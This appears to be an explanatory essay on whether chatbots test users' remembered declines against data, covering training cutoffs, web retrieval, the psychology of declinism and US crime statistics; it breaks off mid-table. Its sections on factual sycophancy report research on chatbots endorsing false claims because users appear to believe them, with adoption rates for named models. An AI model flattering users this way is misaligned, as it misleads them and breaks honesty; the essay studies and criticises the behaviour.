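# Whether chatbots test users' remembered trends against the available data

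## What a remembered trend is and what counts as testing it

A remembered trend is a claim about change over time that rests on the speaker's memory rather than on a record. Examples include "crime is far worse than when I was a child", "food used to cost nothing" and "football was better in the nineties". Many such claims describe a decline, and only some of those declines are real. The tendency to believe that a society or an institution is getting worse is called declinism.

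People now make these claims to chatbots as well as to each other. A chatbot is a program that holds a written conversation using a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text from a huge body of existing text. Many chatbots can also look things up before they reply. A good one would tell users whether the decline they remember is real. It would have to notice that figures could settle the claim, decide to look for them, search without slanting the search towards the user's view, read the figures correctly, and report them even if the user won't like them.

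No study seems to have followed a remembered trend through that whole sequence. Researchers have examined the steps separately, mostly with other kinds of claim, so any answer has to be pieced together from partial evidence. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct case. It put everyday questions to four chatbots with web browsing switched on. Asked about the causes of rising crime in Portugal, ChatGPT argued from data that stopped in 2023. This is a single answer from an old model, in a small study of how people judge chatbots' errors. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) measured people's belief in moral decline before and after a conversation with an AI, but not whether the AI checked that belief.

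### The parts of a trend claim

Checking a claim about change requires the quantity, the place, the start and end dates, the direction and the size. Someone who says that crime is far worse than in their childhood gives a direction ("worse") and a loose size ("far"). The end date is presumably now. The start date depends on the speaker's age, which the chatbot may not have. Even if it does, childhood covers many years. For a 45-year-old writing in 2026, it covers most of the 1980s and 1990s.

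The speaker doesn't name a place, so it could be a country, a town or a street. "Crime" could mean murders, burglaries, everything the police recorded, or everything people suffered, whether or not they told the police. It could also mean a count or a rate per head, and those can move in opposite directions in a town whose population has doubled.

Even a single official source can offer several datasets for testing a remembered trend. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* draws on submissions from American law enforcement agencies and has separate components for general crime, incident-level data, hate crime and attacks on officers. The reports differ in which agencies take part and what qualifies for publication. None of them includes offences that nobody reported to the police.

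A fully specified version of the claim might be "The number of murders per 100,000 people in the United States was at least twice as high in 2025 as in 1985." Anyone with the right time series, meaning the values of one quantity recorded at successive dates, could check that in a minute. But the speaker may have meant something else, such as burglaries in Leeds. The same message can be true on one reading and false on another, so a chatbot has to either choose a reading and tell the user which one it chose, or ask the user what they meant.

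### Where the answer can come from

A chatbot can answer from its training alone. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes. The model then has only what it absorbed from articles, reports and arguments about crime, including mistaken ones. Developers seldom make major updates to a model after release, so its knowledge stops at a cutoff date. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark for locating those dates, explains this limit.

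The cutoff dates are less exact than they appear. Several models in that benchmark had more than one partial cutoff. For the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the training data. A table in Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives February 2025 as the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable.

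Official statistics also come out after a delay. The FBI released its full figures for 2025, which showed a steep fall in violent crime, on 14 August 2026, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The cutoff in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation is 30 April 2026, and Claude Fable 5.1's is June 2026, so neither model can have learned those figures in training. Preliminary figures pointing the same way were out by 20 May, according to States Newsroom's *Preliminary FBI data shows a sharp drop in violent crime* (2026), so Fable 5.1 may have learned those, but GPT-6 Astra can't have. A missing year hardly matters when a speaker is comparing crime now with crime in their 1980s childhood, but a claim that crime has shot up since last summer is entirely about the missing period.

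A model may give an outdated answer even when its training data included the change. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform and found that they often gave the pre-reform answer by default, even when other prompts showed that they had learned of the change. For one group of units that the reform had absorbed into others, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer 89 to 100% of the time when the prompt contained no date. This may be because so much text describes the old map, though the study didn't measure training data. Place names differ from crime rates, but it seems plausible that decades of writing about high crime could similarly outweigh a year of writing about a fall.

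The alternative is retrieval, which means fetching documents or figures from outside the model before answering. The model sends a request, called a tool call, to an outside program such as a search engine. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes the usual arrangement. ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and it typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries. After reviewing the first results, it may send more specific queries. OpenAI warns that the results can be incomplete, outdated or wrong. Some results of a web search for crime trends will be news stories or opinion columns that contain no data series.

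A model can also query a statistics database directly. *Access public data insights faster* (Moscoe, 2026) describes a free service that lets a model query Google's Data Commons, a public collection of statistics, for example to rank the countries of eastern Europe by GDP. This comes closest to what a trend claim needs, because the database can return figures instead of someone's account of them. But a developer has to connect the model to the service first, and a person using an ordinary chatbot can't assume that anyone has.

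Users may not know whether a chatbot's answer draws on current figures or older text. Anthropic's *System prompts* mentions that some chats with Claude run with web search on and others with it off, so the same complaint about crime could get either kind of answer on the same day.

### Factual sycophancy

A chatbot can easily agree with a remembered trend without looking anything up. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model goes too far in accommodating what the user seems to want or believe. The kind that matters most for remembered trends is factual sycophancy, which *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) defines roughly as endorsing a false claim that the model would otherwise reject, because the user appears to believe it.

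To show factual sycophancy, a researcher has to show that the model would otherwise answer correctly, which means asking the same question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's belief attached. A model is factually sycophantic if it says in reply to a neutral question that the American murder rate has fallen since 1985, but then agrees with a user who says it has risen. If it says "risen" both times, its information is missing or out of date, which is a separate fault and needs a different remedy. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) separate the two faults in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* by counting only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt.

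A changed answer isn't proof of sycophancy either. *BASIL* (2025) points out that the user's message may contain valid evidence, which may make the change rational. For example, a user who adds that the local police have just published figures showing a third more burglaries has given the model a reason to change its answer. The definition in *Pander Score* (2026) allows for this by counting only support that follows the user's apparent stance beyond any new evidence supplied. Memories are harder to classify, because a person's recollection of an unlocked front door is some evidence about one street but very little about a country.

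*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as agreement that compromises independent judgment, and explicitly excludes warmth, appropriate empathy and genuine agreement. On that broader definition, a chatbot could be sycophantic about a true claim if it agreed without exercising any judgment.

The user's belief can also be implied rather than stated. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) separates accepting a false claim at face value from moving past a false assumption buried in the message. A chatbot risks the first error when a user says "Crime is far worse now" and the second when a user asks "Why has crime got so much worse?" The Portuguese question also assumed a trend, and a chatbot can answer such a question at length, with sources, without checking whether there is a rise to explain.

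### What counts as a test

A chatbot tests a remembered trend when it finds a relevant record, compares the record with the claim, and bases its answer on the result. A record is relevant if it covers the quantity, place and period in the claim, or comes close enough that the chatbot can tell the user how it differs. For example, a national murder rate can't be used to test a claim about burglaries in one town.

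It is hard to tell from a single reply whether the data determined the answer. A chatbot can run a search, cite two official sources and still give the answer it would have given without them. A researcher can test fairly directly whether the answer would have changed if the figures had shown the opposite, either by supplying altered figures or by giving the same chatbot matched true and false trends.

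Agreement alone therefore doesn't show that a chatbot has tested a trend, since a chatbot that agrees with everyone will be right whenever the user is. Contradicting users by reflex isn't testing either. A model trained on many articles about how people wrongly believe that crime is rising might respond to every complaint by saying that things have improved, and it would then be wrong whenever things really had got worse.

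Hedging is harder to catch because it sounds responsible. "It depends where you live and what you count" is true of nearly every trend, so it doesn't answer a question about any particular one. But a chatbot that gives the national figures and says that none exist for the user's town has tested the trend, even if its reply sounds uncertain. It can also ask which country or decade the user means, as long as it then checks the data.

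Some cases are less clear. A chatbot may recall the right figures from training and base its answer on them without retrieving anything. This is a test of sorts, and it may be good enough for a period whose figures were settled long ago, but the user has no record to inspect and the latest years may be missing. A chatbot may also rely on a credible source that turns out to be wrong, which should still count as testing the trend. Shapira and colleagues argue that a model's revision should be judged by the support available at the time, not by whether the revised answer proved correct. By the same principle, a correct "yes" given without evidence does not count.

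### Two ways to be wrong

Vennemeyer and colleagues sort replies by whether the user is right and whether the model agrees. The model can agree genuinely or disagree incorrectly with a user who is right, and agree sycophantically or disagree correctly with a user who is wrong. Sycophantic agreement gives the false agreement rate, which is the share of false trend claims that the chatbot endorses. Incorrect disagreement gives the false correction rate, which is the share of true trend claims that it rejects.

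An invented example shows why both are needed. Two chatbots each receive 100 true trend claims and 100 false ones, and every reply either agrees with the claim or rejects it.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| True claims it agrees with, out of 100 | 90 | 20 |
| False claims it agrees with, out of 100 | 80 | 10 |
| False agreement rate | 80% | 10% |
| False correction rate | 10% | 80% |
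| Correct replies, out of 200 | 110 | 110 |

A mostly agrees with users' claims and B mostly disagrees, so B flatters its users far less. But both agree with true claims only 10 percentage points more often than with false ones, and both are right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Signal detection theory, a framework for measuring how well a judge picks out a signal from noise, separates this ability, called discrimination, from the judge's lean towards yes or no, called bias. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025), a paper about recommender systems, uses a separate number for each. In the formulas below, H is the share of true claims that the chatbot agrees with, and F is the share of false claims that it agrees with. The standard formula for discrimination is A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / (4H(1 − F)), which gives 0.5 for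 no discrimination and 1 for perfect discrimination. Both chatbots score 0.65. The formula for bias is B″ = ((1 − H)(1 − F) − HF) / ((1 − H)(1 − F) + HF), where a negative value means a lean towards yes. A scores −0.95 and B scores +0.95.

Many tests of sycophancy contain only false claims. If a test used only the false half of the invented set, B would get 90% right and A 20%, and B would look like a careful checker. A chatbot that always hedges would have a false agreement rate of zero, so a fair test has to count hedges separately.

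Real models show a similar pattern. On multiple-choice questions, Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted an answer suggested by the user 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when the suggestion came from a credible source, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, even though half of the suggestions in that comparison were correct and should have changed the model's answer. Opus 5 seems more resistant to suggestions in general than better at judging them. Instructing a single model not to be sycophantic had a similar effect, making it adopt fewer answers from the credible source as well as from the user.

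Vennemeyer and colleagues give some reason to think that the trade-off isn't inevitable. Working with arithmetic and simple facts, they altered a model's internal activity so that it agreed with more false claims, while its agreement with true ones barely changed. But the models in that experiment already had the right answers. With a remembered trend, the chatbot often has to accept a figure from an outside source over the user's word, and sometimes over its own outdated training, which is closer to what Shapira and colleagues tested.

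## Why people remember decline

A user who tells a chatbot that people used to be kinder is probably honestly reporting what they remember. But the memory may be poor evidence, because two ordinary habits of mind can together create an impression of decline when nothing has changed. Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) called this combination "biased exposure and memory" in *The illusion of moral decline*.

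### How a memory of decline can form without one

Biased exposure affects how people see the present, because they pay more attention to bad news about others than to good news, and the mass media report a disproportionate amount of bad news. Most of what people know about strangers comes from these reports, so "people in general" seem worse than the people they deal with themselves. *Perceptions of anomie in society shape support for wealth redistribution* gives the example of a community where the crime rate is stable, but residents come to share a sense that safety is getting worse because the media dwell on isolated incidents.

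Biased memory affects how people see the past. The unpleasantness of a bad memory usually fades faster than the pleasure of a good one, which psychologists call the fading affect bias. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘Moral breakdown is a fake problem’*, Mastroianni gives the example of a school prom. Being rejected for prom is terrible at the time but perhaps funny years later, while a great prom is probably still a good memory.

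Some invented numbers show how the two combine. Suppose someone hears 60 bad stories and 40 good ones about strangers every year, and each story starts with an emotional weight of 1. Bad stories lose 20% of their remaining weight each year and good ones lose 1%. The overall feeling about a year is the weight of its good stories minus the weight of its bad ones.

| Year remembered | Good stories | Bad stories | Overall feeling |
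|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 40 | 60 | −20 |
| 1 year ago | 40 | 48 | −8 |
| 5 years ago | 38 | 20 | +18 |
| 10 years ago | 36 | 6 | +30 |
| 20 years ago | 33 | 1 | +32 |

Every year brought the same mix of news, but this person remembers a decline from a pleasant past to an unpleasant present. Someone who did the same exercise in 1950 would have got the same table. Mastroianni explained in Nautilus' *Is Morality in Decline?* (2023) that people always look bad in the present and seem to have been better in the past.

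Most of the evidence for the fading comes from studies of events in people's own lives. *Life Is Pleasant—and Memory Helps to Keep It That Way!* (Walker, Skowronski and Thompson, 2003) describes three diary studies in which participants rated events from −3 (extremely unpleasant) to +3 (extremely pleasant) as they happened. They rated their feelings about the same events again after 3.5 months, one year or 4.5 years, depending on the study. Feelings about pleasant and unpleasant events had started out equally intense, and both had weakened, but feelings about the unpleasant events had weakened more.

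The diaries are important because most research on the bias relies on people's recollection of how strongly they felt at the time, as Hoehne and Zimprich (2025) note in *Evidence for a fading affect bias in subjectively assessed affect changes*. Errors in that recollection can look like fading. *Marijuana Consumption and Reactivity Are Positively Associated with the Fading Affect Bias* (2026) summarises earlier work that puts the start of the bias within 12 hours of an event, with further growth after about three months.

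Not everyone shows the bias. Walker and colleagues also report an experiment with 65 people, 19 of them mildly depressed, in which pleasant and unpleasant feelings faded equally among the depressed participants. The same pattern appeared in a larger experiment with 337 students. If the bias causes declinism, mildly depressed people should remember less of a decline than others, which would be a useful test of the theory.

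The diary findings may not apply to beliefs about society, for two reasons. The diaries recorded people's own experiences, while beliefs about strangers draw largely on stories about other people. Some research on memory also points the other way. *Depression history and memory bias for specific daily emotions* reports that people often overestimate how much emotion they felt in the past, typically more so for negative emotions. The findings are compatible, because someone can remember a year as more miserable than it was and yet feel little pain about it now. But it isn't obvious whether people rely on the remembered misery or the present feeling when asked how kind others were in 1995.

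### The evidence on moral decline

Mastroianni and Gilbert started with survey archives, where they found 177 questions on whether other people's morality had changed. Pollsters had put these to representative samples of Americans, 220,772 people in all, between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, most respondents said that morality had declined, and this was no more common in recent surveys than in old ones. Most respondents also reported a decline on 86% of another 58 questions, which 354,120 people in 59 other countries answered between 1996 and 2007.

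The respondents did think some things had improved. When pollsters asked about specific groups, 59% said the treatment of African Americans had improved, and about half said the same about the treatment of gay people and people with physical disabilities.

Many of the old questions were vague about what had declined or since when, so Mastroianni and Gilbert also ran their own surveys. In one, 698 Americans rated how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were in 2000, 2010 and 2020, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average ratings were 4.91, 4.76 and 4.39, so the perceived drop in the second decade was more than twice that in the first. The invented table shows a similar pattern because bad memories lose most of their weight in the first few years. However, 2020 was also a strange year to ask people about each other.

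Older participants perceived a larger total decline than younger ones, but only because they were looking back over more years. The perceived decline per year of life didn't differ with age. Conservatives perceived more decline than liberals, but liberals perceived it too. A chatbot therefore has little reason to attribute a claim of decline to the user's age or politics.

A widespread belief in decline could still be correct. No official series records everyday kindness, so Mastroianni and Gilbert looked for repeated survey questions about the present, such as whether people had treated the respondent with respect the day before. They found 107 that pollsters had asked at least twice, at least ten years apart, with 4,483,136 American respondents between 1965 and 2020. If morality had fallen steadily, these answers should have got worse. On average, the year of the survey explained less than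 0.3% of the variation in answers. In 33 samples from outside the United States, with 7.4 million respondents, the figure was below 0.2%.

There is also some evidence from behaviour. For decades, researchers have had people play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by being selfish but both do better if both cooperate. Cooperation in American studies rose by about 10 percentage points between 1956 and 2017. Mastroianni and Gilbert asked people to estimate the change and paid them a bonus for accuracy. Participants guessed that cooperation had fallen by about 10 points, as Mastroianni explained in Dolan's *Psychologists have identified a pervasive illusion* (2023).

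This comparison comes closer than the opinion surveys to testing a remembered trend, because it checks a belief about a defined quantity against a record of that quantity. It also counters the objection that people who hear "Is morality declining?" really answer "Is morality low?" According to a reply to a reader of Experimental History, Mastroianni's newsletter, participants slightly overestimated the overall level of cooperation but still believed, wrongly, that it had fallen.

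Most of the players in the American studies were college students in laboratories, so the rise may not extend to daily life. But *The changes in cooperation among strangers in China* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which combined 254 studies from 1999 to 2019 with 29,249 participants, found an even larger rise there over a shorter period.

### Before birth and among friends

If biased exposure and memory cause the illusion, it should weaken when either is missing. People have no memories of the years before they were born, so they should see little or no decline then. Mastroianni and Gilbert tested this in 2021 with 387 Americans, who rated what people in general were like at five dates.

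| Date | Average rating out of 7 |
|---|---|
| 40 years before the participant's birth | 5.05 |
| 20 years before the participant's birth | 5.14 |
| Year of the participant's birth | 5.13 |
| Year the participant turned 20 | 4.96 |
| 2021 | 4.27 |

The participants saw no decline before they were born and a clear one afterwards. Their ages varied widely, so they can't all have been right about when it began. An earlier survey of 347 other people, in 2020, also found a decline after birth, with ratings falling from 5.20 for the year they were born to 4.89 for the year they turned 20 and 4.28 for the present.

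The flat stretch before birth fits the theory, but it would also appear if people simply had no idea about those years and repeated the last rating they had given. (*Time Machine Experiments*, in which people talked to a model trained on text from before 1930, offered them a different route into a period they couldn't remember.)

The other prediction concerns people one knows well, about whom one has mostly positive information. In a survey of 283 participants, Mastroianni and Gilbert found that people thought the individuals in their own lives had become more moral since 2005, by 0.23 points, but that individuals in general had become less moral, by 0.15 points. This result is less secure because attention and consistency checks had reduced the sample from 500 to 283, and when the excluded participants are included, the decline among people in general is no longer significant.

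In *Perceived changes in trait attributions to others and the self*, Sanbonmatsu, Adams and White (2022) asked about 133 traits and found that people reported their impressions of others becoming more negative over time and their impressions of themselves becoming more positive. One reason they give is that a good impression is easier to overturn than a bad one, because bad behaviour is rarer and seems to reveal more about a person. That could produce a belief in decline even if memories did not fade.

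Mastroianni and Gilbert accept that their tests show only that biased exposure and memory could explain why people believe in moral decline, not that they cause the belief. The evidence that people hold this belief is much stronger than the evidence about why they do.

### Rosy retrospection, youth and changes in oneself

The mechanism above can make a whole society look better in retrospect, but people also recall particular events as better than they felt at the time, a tendency called rosy retrospection. *Temporal Adjustments in the evaluation of events* (Mitchell, Thompson and colleagues, 1997) reports three studies comparing what people expected of a personal event, what they felt during it and what they recalled later. Their expectations and recollections were both more positive than their experience. During the event, distractions, disappointment and a less positive view of themselves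 gave people negative thoughts, but within days they rated the event much more favourably.

Written records can reveal the same kind of memory error. *Writing to your past-self can make you feel better* cites studies in which students remembered getting more A grades than their school transcripts showed, and others in which people remembered their medical test results as better than they were.

People don't always remember the past as better than it was, so a chatbot shouldn't assume that they do. Two years after the first Covid lockdown, *Experience and memory of time and emotions* asked roughly 470 people to recall it and compared their answers with what they had reported in April 2020. They remembered sleeping better and being less bored than they had reported at the time. But they also remembered being less happy, with an average of 3.82 compared with the 4.10 they had reported.

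People recall more events from adolescence and early adulthood than from other periods, which psychologists call the reminiscence bump. It also affects judgements of quality. *Understanding the reminiscence bump* describes a Dutch study by Janssen and colleagues, published in 2012, in which 619 people aged 16 to 80 judged the quality of football players. They were asked to name the five best players of all time, according to *The connotation of “old”*. Participants tended to choose players who had reached the middle of their careers when the participants were adolescents, most commonly 17 years old.

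Someone born in 1978 was 17 in 1995, so this may partly explain the claim that "football was better in the nineties". A person born in 1958 might say the same of the seventies. The study shows that age influences which players come to mind as great, but not that either person is wrong about any particular player. It also suggests that a chatbot could use the user's age to estimate an unspecified comparison period, since the "good" end often lies in their teens or early twenties.

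People can also mistake a change in themselves for a change in the world. *Unrecognized Changes in the Self Contribute to Exaggerated Judgments of External Decline* (Eibach, Libby and Ehrlinger, 2012) proposes that this mistake often leads people to perceive social decline, and gives becoming a parent as one example. A new parent may start to notice fast cars and unlocked gates that were there all along and conclude that the neighbourhood has become more dangerous.

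Mastroianni and Gilbert's surveys don't show this pattern for morality. Being a parent made no significant difference in most of them, and in the one where it did, people without children perceived more decline. But Mastroianni and Gilbert compared parents with other people and didn't follow anyone as they became a parent. They also asked about kindness and honesty, and parenthood may affect how people perceive these less than how they perceive danger.

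People also mistakenly attribute their own present traits to the children of the past, which makes today's children seem worse by comparison. Protzko and Schooler (2022) report in *Who Denigrates Today's Youth?* that well-read people tend to think children enjoy reading less than they used to, and that people who respect authority tend to think children have become less respectful. An avid reader who complains to a chatbot that children no longer enjoy books may therefore be comparing them with a childhood that was never typical.

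All of these biases can contribute to declinism but are distinct from it. *Diverging Paths to the Self* (2025) also distinguishes declinism from nostalgia, which centres on meaningful parts of one's own past. Someone can miss their youth without believing that the country has deteriorated since, and a chatbot doesn't need to look up figures to answer "I miss the summers we had as kids".

### Stable behaviour or shifting standards

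The claim that moral decline is an illusion depends on the stable survey ratings, which may be flawed. If behaviour gets worse but people lower their expectations at the same rate, they will give the same answers every decade when asked whether others treat them with respect. They may still notice the decline when asked to compare the present with the past. This would produce the same combination of results that Mastroianni and Gilbert found.

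They considered the problem, using traffic as an example. If residents of Los Angeles called traffic "heavy" in both 1942 and 2022, it wouldn't follow that traffic had stayed the same. They reply that most of their questions were about specific behaviour, such as whether someone had mugged the respondent or whether the respondent had let a stranger go ahead in a line during the past year. The meaning of "stranger" and "line" can't have changed much between 2010 and 2020, and the answers to these questions didn't change.

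The blogger Scott Alexander criticized this evidence in Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* By his count, only one of the repeated American questions on present conditions went back to the 1960s and three to the 1970s. Most covered roughly 2000 to 2015, which is later than the period people usually mean by the good old days. He also noted that on one of the older questions, whether most people can be trusted, the share saying yes fell from about 45% to about 30% over some 50 years. Mastroianni and Gilbert had counted that change as negligible.

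Alexander suspected that R², the share of variation in answers that the year accounts for, was obscuring the fall in trust, and a short calculation supports him. If trust falls steadily from 45% to 30% and the surveys are evenly spaced, the variance due to the year is 0.15² / 12, or about 0.0019. Individual yes-or-no answers that average 37.5% have a variance of 0.375 × 0.625, or about 0.234. The ratio is 0.8%, the figure Alexander found listed for this question. A fall of 15 percentage points, which most people would call large, can therefore coexist with a year effect of less than 1%, because answers vary much more between individuals in any one year than the average changes over time.

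A reply in Experimental History disputes the size of the fall. The earliest trust surveys were very noisy, so the trend can look flat or steeply downward depending on which year in the 1970s it starts from. The true fall, according to the reply, is "maybe a few percentage points at most". That may be right, but it is a different defence from saying that R² is small. It also means the answer depends on the comparison period, as it often does with remembered trends.

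Alexander's point about dates is only a partial objection, because Mastroianni and Gilbert's participants also perceived a decline between 2000 and 2020, the period the behaviour questions cover best. The evidence that everyday kindness held steady over those two decades while people thought it was falling seems fairly good. The evidence for a claim that reaches back to the 1960s is weak and relies heavily on the laboratory games.

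Alexander's other objection concerns what "morality" means. Someone born in 1940 may have learned that it meant going to church and staying chaste until marriage. By his figures, American church membership fell from 75% to 50% between 1940 and 2020, so that person would be right, by their own standard, that morality had declined. Mastroianni and Gilbert left church attendance out because Americans disagree about its moral relevance.

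On this view, each generation absorbs the standards of its childhood and then watches society move away from them, which would also explain why the perceived decline starts around birth. Participants in the birth survey rated people 40 years before their birth somewhat lower than people 20 years before it, which fits this view slightly better than it fits biased memory. The difference isn't significant in the main analysis, but it becomes significant when the excluded participants are put back in.

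Alexander softened his criticism in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 283* after reading Mastroianni's explanation that the paper is mainly about kindness and honesty. He accepted that the new surveys, which use those words, make the paper's point for people alive today. He still doubted that "kind" has a fixed meaning. His example was the biblical Abraham, who fed every guest but also kept slaves, so a Bronze Age judge and a modern one would judge his kindness very differently.

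A user who complains that "people have no respect any more" could be talking about queue-jumping, swearing or church, so a chatbot that cites the cooperation games in reply may be correcting a claim the user never made. Claims about crime, prices and sport are easier to match to data, because at least some of them have an agreed unit.

### Real declines that people miss

Changing standards can also hide a real decline. Ecologists call this shifting baselines. Each generation treats the state of nature it first knew as normal, and so overlooks what earlier generations lost.

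If a fish stock halves every 30 years from 1950, someone who starts fishing in 2010 begins with a quarter of the 1950 stock and takes that as normal. By 2020 they remember a loss of about a fifth, while a record that started in 1950 would show a loss of about four fifths. Their memory is accurate for the years it covers, but it understates the decline since 1950 because it starts too late.

Survey answers can also miss a deterioration when people move away from it. Alexander noted that 34% of Americans in the 1960s and 37% in recent surveys said there was somewhere near their home where they would be afraid to walk alone at night. Between those surveys, the recorded rate of violent crime rose to about 2.5 times its earlier level. He suggested that many people had moved to the suburbs when crime rose, and felt about as safe there as city residents had felt before. He also acknowledged that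 crime has fallen a good deal since its peak in the early 1990s. The same data therefore support a memory of improvement or decline, depending on when the memory starts.

*The Improvement Default* argues that people presume improvement when they lack information, and cites earlier research in which people wrongly perceived improvement in themselves and those close to them. Declinism is therefore a poor guide to which claims a chatbot should check. A user who says "the fishing here has always been like this" is also making a claim about change over time, and checking it may require records that go back further than living memory.

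## What the records show for crime, prices and sport

Of the three subjects, crime has the best evidence. The American polling firm Gallup has asked people about crime in most years since 1989, and their answers can be compared with two official records. There is less evidence of this kind for prices, and for sport it covers only some of what people complain about.

### What Americans say about crime

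Gallup asks at least 1,000 adults whether there is more or less crime in the United States than a year ago. *Perception and Reality* (Lopez and Graham, 2026) compares their answers with crime rates. The share saying "more" peaked at 89% in 1992 and fell to 42% by 2001, as crime was falling. Crime rates also fell nearly every year from 2005 to 2024, but on average 69% of respondents said that crime had risen.

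The gap has narrowed since 2023. The table compares Gallup's results with changes in police-recorded crime rates for the same calendar year, calculated from the FBI's figures.

| Year | Said crime had risen | Violent crime rate | Property crime rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 77% | −2.0% | −1.6% |
| 2024 | 64% | −4.9% | −9.2% |
| 2025 | 49% | −9.7% | −12.8% |

The 2023 figure comes from Gallup's report for that year, and the other two from Gallup's *Crime in U.S. Seen as Less Serious for Second Straight Year* (2025). Asher reported in *Americans’ Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality* (2026) that the share fell again in November 2026, to 46%, the lowest since 2001. That is still a large share, given that the FBI's preliminary count for the first half of 2026 showed violent crime down 10.6% and murder down 23.0% from the same months of 2025.

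Asher also points out that Gallup doesn't define "crime". The 77% in 2023 were therefore a little less wrong than they seem, because some may have been thinking of car theft, the rate of which rose by 13% that year.

In 2025, 30% of people told Gallup that crime had risen in their own area, while 49% said it had risen in the country. Police figures show that violent crime fell in cities of every size, in suburbs and in rural counties, with no sign of the sharp rises in a few places that could make both groups right. Mastroianni and Gilbert found a similar gap between people's views of their acquaintances' morality and of everyone else's.

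Perceptions of particular cities can be just as inaccurate. Gallup asked about the safety of 16 cities in 2026, and Asher found that five of the six rated least safe were on course for their lowest murder rates in at least 60 years. A city can be safer than it used to be and still be more dangerous than others, but the ratings also bore little resemblance to the cities' recorded rates of violent crime.

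### Politics and the one-year question

Gallup asks only about the past year, so its results are an imperfect guide to remembered trends. News and politics probably influence the answers more than childhood memories do.

Beliefs about crime shift sharply when the presidency changes party. In 2024, under President Biden, 90% of Republicans said that crime had risen. By November 2026, under President Trump, 35% did. Among Democrats, the share rose from 29% to 45% over the same two years, though crime fell throughout. The Marshall Project (2025) describes the same reversal under earlier presidents. By Asher's count, supporters of the president's party were less likely than supporters of the other party to report a rise in 27 of the last 32 years in which Gallup asked.

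Lopez and Graham analysed about 7,500 responses from 2009 to 2021 and found that party made no significant difference after accounting for other factors, including local crime and people's views of the economy. This seems to contradict the evidence above, but their model also included approval of the president. People who approved had 55% lower odds of saying that crime had risen. Approval mostly follows party, so including it would absorb much of party's effect. The data also spanned presidents from both parties, so Republican pessimism under Obama would partly cancel out Democratic pessimism under Trump.

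People were also more likely to perceive a national rise in crime if their own household had been a victim. Each additional type of crime that the household had suffered in the past year raised the odds by about 30%. A higher property crime rate in the respondent's county also raised the odds, but a higher violent crime rate made no significant difference in the full model. So people seem to respond to crime around them, mainly the common kinds, and use it to answer a question about the whole country.

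### How the two crime records work

The FBI compiles police crime figures from local agencies' reports. For 2025 it had data from 17,075 agencies, covering 96.2% of the population, and estimated the rest. Its long-running series counts only the most serious offence in each incident, so a robbery that ends in murder adds one murder and no robbery. The FBI now collects more detailed reports from most agencies, but converts them to the older format to continue the series.

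*Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Bureau of Justice Statistics, 2025) covers the other record, the National Crime Victimization Survey. The bureau, part of the Justice Department, interviews a large sample of people aged 12 or over about crimes they have experienced, whether or not they told the police. In 2024 they described 23.3 violent incidents per 1,000 people, of which they had reported 11.2 to the police.

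The survey also has gaps. It can't cover murder because it relies on interviewing victims, and it leaves out young children, homeless people, people in institutions and crimes against businesses. Truman and Tapp (2026), in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*, report that 53% of eligible households completed interviews in 2025. No interviews took place in October and November because government funding had lapsed, so the bureau gave extra weight to the other four months of that half-year.

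The survey is also much noisier than the police count because it is based on a sample. *The Nation’s Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (Remrey and Tinney, 2026) gives a 2024 rate for serious violence (rape or sexual assault, robbery and aggravated assault) of 8.9 per 1,000, with a margin of error from 7.4 to 10.4. A 10% change from one year to the next could easily be due to chance.

Murder has a second record that doesn't depend on the police count. *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics* (Lohr, 2025) compares the FBI's murder rate with the rate from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's vital statistics system. Both rose sharply during the pandemic and had fallen back to pre-2017 levels by 2024. A chatbot can therefore describe trends in murder with more confidence than trends in almost any other crime.

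The survey's figures arrive even later than the FBI's. Its preliminary estimates for 2025 came out in October 2026, two months after the FBI's full report, and the final ones aren't due until 2027. When Gallup asks its question each autumn, there is no complete record of the year it asks about. If someone had asked a chatbot in November 2026 whether crime had risen that year, it could only have offered half a year of provisional police figures.

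Sources can differ a good deal on how much crime has fallen. FBI data showed murder down 23.0% in the first half of 2026, while a sample of 590 agencies in the Crime Index showed it down 17% (Asher, 2026, *Summarizing a Historic 2025 Crime Report with Charts & Tables*). Violent crime fell 10.6% in the FBI data and 6% in the Crime Index. It is clear enough that both murder and violent crime fell, but it would be a mistake to quote either source's figures as settled.

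### What the records show

Both the survey and the police record show a large long-term fall in crime. Lopez and Graham report that the survey rate fell from 79.8 violent incidents per 1,000 people in the 1990s to 23.3 in 2024. Asher found that in the police record, the violent crime rate in 2025 was the lowest since 1968, and the property crime rate was the lowest since at least 1960. The murder rate, 4.1 per 100,000, tied with 1955 and 1956 for the lowest since the FBI's estimates began in 1936.

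The 45-year-old who says that crime is far worse than in their childhood is therefore wrong about the United States as a whole. A 70-year-old, who turned 12 in about 1968, may be partly right. The recorded rate of violent crime was lower for most of their childhood than it is now, but the murder rate was not. That comparison is uncertain because police in the 1960s may have recorded a smaller share of violent crimes than police do now.

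Shorter periods give a more mixed picture. These are the FBI's rates per 100,000 people.

| Offence | 2006 | 2014 | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
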